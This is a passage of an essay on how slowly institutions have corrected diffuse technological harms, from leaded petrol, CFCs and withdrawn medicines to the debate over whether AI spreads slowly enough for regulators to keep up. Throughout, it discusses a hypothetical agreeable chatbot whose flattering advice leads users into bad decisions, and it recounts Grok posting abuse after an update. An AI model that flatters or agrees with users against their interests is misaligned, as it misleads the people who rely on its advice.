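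The formula counts years of use, but some harms fade when use stops while others last. A user may soon forget a week of empty compliments. But the man who left his job on bad advice does not get it back when the developer corrects the chatbot's tone, and a patient who was diagnosed late does not regain the lost time. For lasting harms, a remedy has to repair past damage as well as prevent more.

Lost skill could belong in either group. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. AI help improved their performance at first, but after 10 to 15 minutes of using it, they did worse without it and gave up more easily. The experiments measured this effect straight after the help stopped, so they do not show whether it lasts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which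 reviews this research, calls the evidence from longer-term use suggestive, because comparing people's skills before and after they adopt AI does not rule out other causes. It also describes an experiment in which unrestricted AI help left high-school students worse at unaided mathematics, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the problem. Some of this harm may be preventable without taking AI away.

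The value of a late remedy also depends on the kind of harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures do much more good before the disease has spread widely, and suggests that the case for forceful intervention may weaken over time. The comparison fits harms that spread by themselves or happen to each person once, but it fits the agreeable chatbot less well. If the chatbot's harm recurs with every year of use, introducing the remedy a year earlier still spares nearly the whole population a year of exposure, even when almost everyone already uses the product.

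### Decisions that stay correctable

According to Croy, whether a decision is corrigible in Collingridge's sense depends on the cost of monitoring for errors, the time needed to respond, and the cost of an error while it lasts. Genus and Stirling add Collingridge's "control cost", the expense of applying the remedy. When nobody can estimate this cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to technologies including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

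A large chatbot shows most of these signs, as it runs in expensive data centres and serves an enormous number of people from one system. But its tone is much easier to change than the data centres are, so it does well on speed of response. The developer can easily monitor how often the model agrees with people, because it has the conversations, but finding out what those people did next is harder. The chatbot does worst on the harm from errors. Each bad answer may do little damage, but the same fault reaches every user at once. A developer could reduce that harm by giving a new version to a small, randomly chosen group and following what happens to them before releasing it to everyone. This would delay the release, and a competitor might not wait.

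Now suppose a public agency uses AI to decide a million benefit claims a year. Its supplier could correct the software quickly, but the agency might first have to renegotiate a contract, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff. It would also have to reopen old claims. Monitoring is difficult because many people who are wrongly refused will never appeal. If the agency has let its caseworkers go, it may have no other way to decide claims while it repairs the system.

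According to *Who Can Change Course?*, an agency like this would need a way to record evidence of a problem, access to an authority responsible for the decision, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to act on it. It would also need feasible alternatives that remain available over time. The agency could still keep the system after a complaint if it documented its reasons and remained able to change its decision.

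An agency could keep an alternative available by having caseworkers decide a random 5 per cent of claims by hand. Suppose they refuse 20 per cent of their claims and the AI refuses 20.5 per cent of the rest. With 50,000 claims in the manual group, that gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, so within a year the agency would have good evidence that the software was turning away about 4,750 more people than its own staff would have. Because claims were assigned at random, the comparison would also provide most of the evidence needed to attribute the gap to the software. The caseworkers would stay in practice, but the agency would have to pay them every year, including years in which they found nothing wrong. Croy's problem of knowing how much to spend on corrigibility is smaller here, because the agency can at least estimate how much a wrongful refusal costs a claimant and decide how small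 an error it wants to be able to detect. Keeping only 0.5 per cent of claims for caseworkers would save most of their wages, but a year's results could not reliably distinguish a half-point gap from chance.

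## How long past corrections took

The 12-year correction lag in the example above was an assumption, and actual lags have varied widely. The maker of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, withdrew it from the West German market four years after its launch. Americans burned leaded petrol for half a century before the federal government limited its lead content. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001, with a second volume in 2013) is the best-known collection of such histories. The agency asked specialists in each hazard to date the early warnings, explain how people used or ignored them, and describe the consequences.

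### Six well-known cases

The table below gives the same four kinds of date for each of six cases. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and "car safety" means protecting a car's occupants in a crash.

| Case | First mass use | First credible warning | Broad scientific agreement | First binding restriction in a major market | Warning to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
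| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 1922 | Late 1970s | 1972 (West Germany), 1973 (US) | 50 years |
| Asbestos | 1880s | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1960s for cancers | 1931 (UK dust controls) | 33 years |
| Cigarettes | 1910s–20s | 1950 | 1964 | 1965 (US health warnings) | 15 years |
| CFCs | 1950s | 1974 | 1988 | 1978 (US, most spray cans), 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | 4 or 13 years |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1962 | 1961 (withdrawn in West Germany) | Weeks |
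| Car safety | 1910s–20s | 1930s | 1950s | 1966 (US) | About 30 years |

The leaded petrol dates come mostly from Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, puts the fuel's share of the US market at 90 per cent between 1930 and 1976. The dates for the other cases are commonly cited but less secure. The cigarette dates start in 1950, with the first large British and American studies, and starting from a smaller German study of 1939 would add 11 years. Thalidomide's manufacturer withdrew it under public pressure, so its entry is not strictly a binding restriction.

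The last column understates the time to an effective remedy, because the first restriction was often weak. Britain made rules to control dust in asbestos factories in 1931 but did not ban asbestos until 1999. *The Precautionary Principle*, a review by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, gives a projection of 500,000 asbestos deaths in six West European countries by 2029. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked when Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets, and that share took some 40 years to halve.

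Governments did not always wait for scientists to agree. They restricted both lead in petrol and CFCs while experts were still arguing.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted to stop its new engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead prevented this. Ethanol did too. That October Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a 30 per cent ethanol blend and praised how cleanly it burned. But ethanol was likely to be much less profitable. In 1924 GM, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive, and they kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature.

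Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked GM about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In 1923 and 1924, about a dozen workers who made the lead additive died, many after hallucinations and paranoia. Newspapers covered the deaths prominently, and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol.

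The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". A scientific committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful, and urged the government to pay for further research. The government never did, and Ethyl and GM ran and funded all the studies of the additive for the next 40 years.

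The workers' deaths, an acute harm, drew attention to the factories, where employers could take precautions. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom Ethyl was also paying as a consultant, argued that 27 months of public use without visible poisonings showed the fuel was safe. That was a reasonable test for sudden poisoning, but it was very poor at detecting slow damage. An AI developer could make the same mistake if deaths linked to its chatbot stopped and it took that as evidence that the chatbot's everyday advice was sound.

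Competitors also struggled to warn people about leaded petrol. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, ordered them to stop criticising it, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe".

### Patterson and the contaminated control group

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory had been funded by Ethyl, DuPont and GM, was the industry's main authority on lead. He compared workers who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant. When he found lead in both groups, he concluded that some lead in the body was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics objected that the second group had breathed the fumes too. Kehoe looked for people who had not, and chose a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead there as well, and for the rest of his career he treated this as proof that ordinary levels were safe.

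Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution because of his work on the age of the Earth, which he had calculated from minerals to be 4.5 billion years. His measurements required samples free of stray lead, but he found it everywhere. He took this as a sign that human activity had contaminated the whole environment, and looked for uncontaminated material. He tested tuna from the deep Pacific, ancient mummies, and cores of Greenland ice, which he could slice and date to show how lead in the air had changed over time.

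Patterson argued in 1965 that his contemporaries carried far more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. (Needleman and Gee give the ratio as about 600 in one passage and 100 in another.) If so, Kehoe's Mexican farmers had never been an unexposed group, and "normal" lead levels were merely typical. Patterson suggested replacing the word "normal".

A study can miss most of a harm if its control group was also exposed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the natural level of lead is 1 unit, that ordinary people carry 100 and that factory workers carry 150. A study comparing the workers with ordinary people measures the effect of the workers' extra 50 units but misses the effect of the 99 units above the natural level that both groups carry. This mistake was especially bad for lead, because each added unit does more damage at low levels. According to a later analysis of seven groups of children,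 raising lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood lowers IQ by about six points, considerably more than raising it from 10 to 20.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. But in 1966 he testified at a Senate hearing, and by the early 1970s the federal government was funding independent research on children.

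Herbert Needleman, who wrote the chapter with Gee, did some of that research, so the chapter is partly a participant's account. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had IQs about five points lower. The industry dismissed the difference as small. It may be small for one child, and no parent could detect it, but it matters more across a population. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Shifting the whole curve down by five points would more than double the share of children with severe difficulties, those scoring below 70, from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. It would also cut the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

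The decisive push to remove lead from petrol came from the need to cut other exhaust pollutants. GM planned to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970 by fitting its cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The company, which had sold its share of Ethyl eight years earlier, therefore announced that lead would have to be removed from petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued limits on health grounds in 1973. A lower court threw them out, but an appeal court upheld them in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

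The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, Britain stopped selling it in 2000, 17 years after the government accepted that it should be phased out. West Germany set its first limit on lead in petrol in 1972, on scientific advice and without much public pressure.

### CFCs

Midgley also invented CFCs. They were neither flammable nor toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s and in vast numbers of spray cans after the Second World War. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases were stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, so the warning was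 based on theory and laboratory chemistry.

Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, other propellants were available, and the United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. Progress then stalled as industry used more CFCs for refrigeration, making foam and cleaning electronics. Scientists revised their calculations and predicted a smaller loss of ozone, and DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes.

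In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. Scientists had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and by 1996 rich countries had ended nearly all production.

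Action on ozone-depleting gases from 1987 onwards avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to United Nations Environment Programme figures cited in slides from a call held by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013). Some harm was already unavoidable. The European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years, because both the gases and the disease act slowly.

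CFCs count as the fast case because people usually measure the time to a correction from the warning. Measured from mass use in the 1950s, restricting CFCs took 25 to 35 years, and ending production in rich countries took about 40. For leaded petrol, asbestos, cigarettes and cars, the time from mass use to a first restriction was about 50 years. The times from mass use vary less than the times from the warning, which range from 4 to 50 years. Molina and Rowland saved time by predicting the harm from CFCs before anyone could detect it in patients.

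### Medicines and workplace rules

Writers choose famous cases because they make good stories. Two larger series avoid this selection bias by including every case that fits a definition. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines withdrawn between 1950 and 2014, identified from regulators' records, World Health Organization lists, reference books and journals. It excludes herbal and over-the-counter products and anything withdrawn for purely commercial reasons. The table gives the median number of years, with the range for the middle half of cases in brackets.

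| Interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

These intervals end when the first country acts. Only 9 per cent of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 39 per cent were withdrawn in just one country, so patients elsewhere often waited longer or are still waiting. Withdrawals were rarest in Africa. The series also leaves out harmful medicines that no country ever withdrew.

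Newer medicines seem to have been withdrawn faster, but this is partly due to the cut-off date. A medicine launched in 2004 could enter the series only if a country withdrew it within about ten years, whereas one launched in 1961 had more than half a century. Onakpoya and colleagues found that harms came to light sooner over time, but they found no consistent fall in the delay between the first report of harm and withdrawal. Even so, more than 80 per cent of withdrawals since 1985 came within five years of that report.

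The other series comes from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The report covers all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed between 1981 and 2010. The time from OSHA's first public notice to the final rule ranged from 15 months to 19 years and averaged 7 years and 9 months. The median was also about 7.8 years, and the middle half of the standards took between 4.2 and 10.7 years.

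This measure starts only when OSHA announces that it is working on a rule, so it omits the earlier years in which workers were getting hurt and researchers were finding out why. It also omits unfinished rules, such as one on silica dust that OSHA began in 1997 and was still writing in 2012. On the other hand, OSHA is an unusually slow regulator. EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a trade press report, puts its average time to issue a rule at 50 per cent longer than the EPA's.

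OSHA's average time to issue a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. Officials and outside experts blamed the slow pace on added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and demanding courts. The nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took an average of 55 months. Congress had also excused at least three of those nine from some of the usual procedures, so deadlines alone may not explain the difference.

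### What separates fast corrections from slow ones

Thalidomide caused limb defects so rare and striking that a few doctors could recognise the pattern from their own patients. Medicines regulators still rely heavily on this kind of recognition, and case reports were the best evidence available in 71 per cent of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. The method works badly when a product makes a common illness slightly more common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which many of its users might have had anyway, and it stayed on sale for five years until a placebo-controlled trial exposed the danger in 2004. Bad decisions about jobs would be even harder to trace to AI this way, because they are more common than heart attacks and people don't report them to doctors.

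Monitoring can make up for this if it begins before anyone needs the data. Readings from Halley Bay showed what ozone levels had been before the loss began. Patterson had to work out earlier lead levels from ice and mummies because nobody had measured them early enough.

When a hazard has few producers, a remedy comes faster once they accept the need for one, but until then they may find it easier to control the evidence. The small number of producers probably helped governments negotiate over CFCs. Leaded petrol, however, depended on essentially one American supplier, which used its position to dominate research for 40 years.

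Having a substitute available did not guarantee a quick correction either. Ethanol was available before the first gallon of leaded petrol went on sale, but by the 1960s the fuel industry had largely forgotten it. The outcome changed because GM needed unleaded petrol to protect its catalytic converters. DuPont likewise came to support limits on CFCs when it could expect to sell the replacements. In both cases, correction sped up once a powerful company stood to gain from it.

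Organised opposition slowed most of the long cases. Ethyl and DuPont sued the EPA, and cigarette makers spent decades disputing the evidence on cancer. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* includes a passage from the 2001 report that describes the lack of political will as apparently even more important than the lack of trusted information. The two are hard to separate for lead, because the companies that opposed regulation also produced most of the information. Six cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributes.

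### Warnings that were wrong

Faster correction is only desirable if most of the warnings are right. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 report, it asked industry for cases in which governments had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable examples. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and collected 88 cases that critics had called overreactions.

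They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Just four cases passed:

- mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
- measures against a blight of maize

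About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, which is a stronger conclusion than their numbers support. They started from a list of critics' complaints rather than a list of warnings, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. If all the uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30. Their definition also leaves out false alarms that did damage without any regulation. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led many parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count because governments did not restrict the vaccine.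 Even among the four, the harm was not purely economic, since the swine flu programme caused some deaths.

The study shows that many supposed false alarms were not false, but it gives little guidance on how many of today's warnings about AI are correct. An institution that acted on all of them within months would make mistakes, so Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse applies to the restrictions it imposes as much as to the technology.

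### From these cases to AI

Diffuse harms took decades to correct in the past. Concluding from this that diffuse harms from AI will take decades too requires assuming that the recorded cases are typical, that institutions are no faster now, and that AI resembles the technologies in the record.

The recorded cases are not typical. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), from the European Environment Agency, consists mostly of cases in which people ignored a warning that proved right, because the agency set out to learn from failures. Many of the specialists who wrote for the agency in 2001 had taken part in the events they described, including Farman on ozone. Such collections seldom include hazards that a company fixed within a year, so famous cases make correction look slower than it was. They also leave out harms that nobody has noticed, which remain uncorrected.

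These two omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Suppose that of 100 diffuse harms, institutions quietly fixed 40 within five years, took decades to fix 20 famous ones, and never noticed the other 40. The famous cases would then misrepresent the harms that institutions corrected, most of which took less than five years. But they would be roughly representative of diffuse harms as a whole, since the median harm would have taken decades to fix. If institutions had instead fixed 60 quickly and failed to notice 20, the median would be under five years.

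Institutions seem to learn field by field, so correction has become faster in some fields but not in others. Thalidomide led many countries to test medicines more strictly and collect reports of side effects, and harms from medicines now come to light sooner. American workplace rules did not improve in this way. Other changes make faster correction harder. Envirotech Online's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) reports the European Environment Agency's view that technologies now spread around the world so quickly that they outstrip society's capacity to understand and respond to their effects. AI developers can borrow methods from medicine, but they would still need to set up a system for reporting chatbots' side effects.

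The comparison between AI and earlier technologies is the weakest part of the argument, because AI poses several kinds of hazard. A tool that misreads hospital scans is rather like a medicine, because there are identifiable patients, records, and professionals who can compare cases. The harm from an agreeable chatbot is more like that from leaded petrol, but the chatbot is far easier to change, since removing lead required new fuels, new cars and changes at refineries.

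Patterson's discovery suggests that a fair comparison group will become harder to find as more people use chatbots. The remaining non-users may differ in age, income or temperament, and many of them still read text and take advice that chatbots helped to produce. A researcher in 2035 who compares heavy users with light ones could repeat Kehoe's mistake of using a comparison group that was itself exposed. The best protection is to measure now how people make decisions, before the comparison group disappears.

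A developer could avoid this problem by testing new versions on randomly chosen users. Ethyl could not do this, because nobody could randomly assign the air that American children breathed. Such tests could make it much faster to attribute harm to AI than it was to attribute harm to lead, if someone runs them and publishes the results. If only the developer can run them, outsiders are in much the same position as the health officials who depended on Kehoe's laboratory.

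When doctors can trace a visible injury to a single product, correction takes about 3 to 19 years from launch, judging by the middle half of the medicines launched after 1960. Where the remedy is a formal rule, writing it has typically taken 4 to 11 years, on top of the time needed to recognise the hazard. For harms that are delayed and hard to trace, the first binding restriction came roughly 25 to 50 years after mass use began, and an effective remedy often came later. That last range rests on five hand-picked cases and could easily be wrong by a decade or more. A fault like the chatbot's flattery could be corrected much sooner, but this would mostly require finding and proving the harm faster, because those steps took most of the 50 years in the case of lead.

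## Whether AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to keep up

A correction lag of 25 to 50 years would do much less damage if AI took as long to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, which is a big part of why they think society can adapt. Their reasoning depends on three premises:

1. AI causes benefits and harms when people use it, not when a company develops it.
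2. Uses with serious consequences spread only as fast as organisations change, which takes decades.
3. Institutions can act within that time.

The premise about use is easy to accept for diffuse harms, since a chatbot can flatter people only if they talk to it. Narayanan and Kapoor restated the premise in a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They describe a long chain of causes between a new capability and its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. They think this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology. The remaining dispute is over how fast important uses spread and how fast institutions respond.

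### Why important uses spread slowly

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, in Second Thoughts, summarises how AI spreads in four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Slides by Narayanan and Kapoor for a World Bank conference give an example from programming, in which the method is a large language model and the product is an AI code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and in the last stage people have software tailored closely to their own needs.

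The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses electrification as its main historical example. The economist Paul David found that electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the whole factory layout around production lines. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers and give them more autonomy. Firms in each industry could discover what worked only by experimenting.

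Safety concerns slow the spread of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these tools still rely on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small set of hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used, as the sepsis tool showed, and regulators often require such tests.

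A model that does well in tests may also be a long way from a useful product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that scoring 90 per cent on a programming benchmark does not show that a model can build working software. (The report is not fully independent of the essay, since Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser.) But a usable product may still arrive in much less than the 40 years David measured for electricity, because that period ended only when factories had reorganised. The time to first use is the relevant measure for a harm that begins as soon as people use a product.

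Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that each assisted hour became about 25 per cent more productive. That gain is useful, but it has little effect on the economy when AI assists with so few hours.

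The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20 per cent of people had adopted after three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also describe its adoption as unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while many chatbots are free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the computer if measured by use. *AI is not normal technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better precedents than the computer, and these took off in years rather than decades. They do seem to be better precedents for a chatbot on a phone.

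### When regulation would come too late

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators could act too late if people adopted AI fast enough. When they wrote their essay in April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no rules prevented it. They named the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric to track, so new evidence could count against their view.

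They also accept that slow regulation is a problem even if AI never spreads any faster. Cars took decades to become common in the United States, for example, and the federal government still needed half a century to restrict leaded petrol. If AI took 40 years to transform the economy, as electricity did, but institutions took 50 years to correct its diffuse harms, the slow spread would have reduced the damage, but institutions would still not have kept up.

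In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the social effects of AI are hard to predict. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which did not happen on the scale they feared. Fewer expected AI companions to become so common, or flattering chatbots to contribute to delusions. Institutions therefore have to react to surprises, which takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have said more clearly that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

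In a 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they were more pessimistic about institutions, writing that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures had weakened the US government's ability to act. Both sides of the debate over AI supported transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government had taken no concrete action on them. This weakens the premise that institutions can act in time, at least in the United States.

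### Harms that need no reorganisation

The premise that important uses of AI spread slowly is most convincing for institutions like hospitals and courts. When a hospital buys software to predict sepsis, managers hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to patient records and train the staff, and a regulator may review the product first. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to find a fault. A court that wants software to assess defendants faces similar delays.

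A man wondering whether to leave his job can ask an AI app that is already on his phone. He does not have to redesign a factory or retrain anyone, and no committee reviews the answer.

When Narayanan and Kapoor discuss consequential uses of AI, they have in mind tasks in which a single error can do serious harm, such as deciding whether to grant someone bail. Organisations are careful with these tasks because they know how badly an error could hurt them. In a diffuse harm, each error does little damage, and the total becomes serious only because there are so many errors. The safeguards that slow the spread of AI in hospitals therefore don't apply, although the total harm could be just as large.

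Hours of use can also be misleading. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so the 300 million people seeking advice each week in the invented example would be only about a quarter of them. If each person had one five-minute conversation a week, it would take up less than 0.1 per cent of their waking hours. This would barely show up in a survey of time use, but there would still be 30,000 bad decisions a week.

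Time spent using AI is a better measure for some other diffuse harms. If people lose skills by relying on AI, the loss probably grows with the hours they use it, and five minutes a week would do little damage. The low share of work hours spent using AI is therefore good evidence against a rapid, widespread loss of professional skill, but poor evidence about the effects of advice, because one short conversation can affect a major decision.

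Personal use has also grown faster than use at work. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that between August 2024 and August 2025 the share of working-age Americans who used generative AI outside work rose from 36.0 to 48.7 per cent, while the share who used it for work rose from 33.3 to 37.4 per cent. The increase outside work was about three times as large, as one would expect if organisations slow adoption and individuals can avoid that delay.

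### Deployment against diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who describe AI as spreading very fast confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

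Narayanan and Kapoor are also unimpressed by a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Many of these people were curious early adopters, and two months is too short for anyone to change how they work. A year later, they say, the number had only doubled to about 200 million. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025 and 1.2 billion by September 2026. Even if the early figures counted users differently, growth clearly did not stay slow for long.

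The distinction between deployment and diffusion is correct, but slow diffusion protects people only from capabilities they have to choose to use. A change in a chatbot's tone requires no such choice. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT more flattering, people already in the habit of asking it for advice receive the change automatically.

For example, according to the same 2025 guide, the use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chose between them and faster models. Users had ignored the option for nearly a year before OpenAI changed the default. A developer could deliver an improvement or a fault in the same way.

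Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI developers have removed what they call a buffer by deploying new capabilities to everyone at once. The internet had this buffer in the 1990s, when computers were expensive, connections were slow and there were few websites. Many people first went online at work or at a friend's house, so they had some practice by the time they had a connection at home, and they learned to avoid the dangers as their use grew. Narayanan and Kapoor think simultaneous deployment has probably made AI's diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use AI for something new.

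Losing the buffer of gradual adoption may matter more for diffuse harms than they suggest. When people adopt a technology at different times, the first users discover some of its problems before most others are exposed. If a fault reaches every user in the same week, nobody can discover it before the others are exposed, and researchers have no unexposed users for comparison.

### Scott Alexander's objections

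Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Alexander, a doctor and writer, had also worked on the group's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Some of his objections concern how capable AI will become, and others how quickly people are adopting it. Only the objections about adoption matter much for the agreeable chatbot, because today's chatbots already have every capability it needs.

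Alexander expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become powerful enough to overcome many of the barriers that slow its use, for example by helping companies influence officials and cut red tape. He also disputes that AI has to learn from slow real-world experience. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so in principle AI could learn from far less data. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove barriers outside the system, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

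The two camps later described their differences in a joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expect progress to be continuous. The *AI 2027* group expects it to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual year-to-year growth. This disagreement could take years to resolve, but people can already measure adoption.

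Alexander argues mainly that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. His example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025, after an update, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and Alexander says, without giving data, that millions of people went back to asking it factual questions once it was restored. The failure was so obvious that X responded within hours, and a less obvious fault would probably take longer to address. Still, the episode shows that a company can release a badly flawed system to a very large audience without the caution a hospital would use.

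He also points out that professionals can use AI without waiting for their institutions. He cites a finding that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that he and many of his colleagues ask language models to look for problems in their treatment plans. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models. If a third of doctors used them, for instance, 76 per cent of that group would be about a quarter of all doctors.

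Narayanan and Kapoor use a different survey, by the American Medical Association. Most doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider second opinions a sensible use, because even an unreliable system can help catch errors. They also point out that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from handing over their decisions.

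Both sides are describing much the same practice, in which a doctor makes a plan and asks a chatbot to criticise it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the doctor remains in charge, while Alexander points out that the chatbot has entered medicine without an institution approving it. Alexander's observation is more worrying for diffuse harms. If a chatbot agreed slightly too readily with doctors' plans, the hospital could hardly investigate, because it would have no contract with the developer and perhaps no record that its doctors had used the chatbot.

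Alexander also doubts that hours of use measure importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but it has still transformed shopping. This example supports the point about advice, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right to count hours when they discuss jobs and growth, because an economy needs many hours of AI use before its productivity changes much.

### Derek Thompson's objection

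Thompson accepts the economic half of the normal-technology view. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, he noted that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. But he thinks AI poses unusual dangers, including in hacking and biology, and that its unexpected capabilities may justify extraordinary government action.

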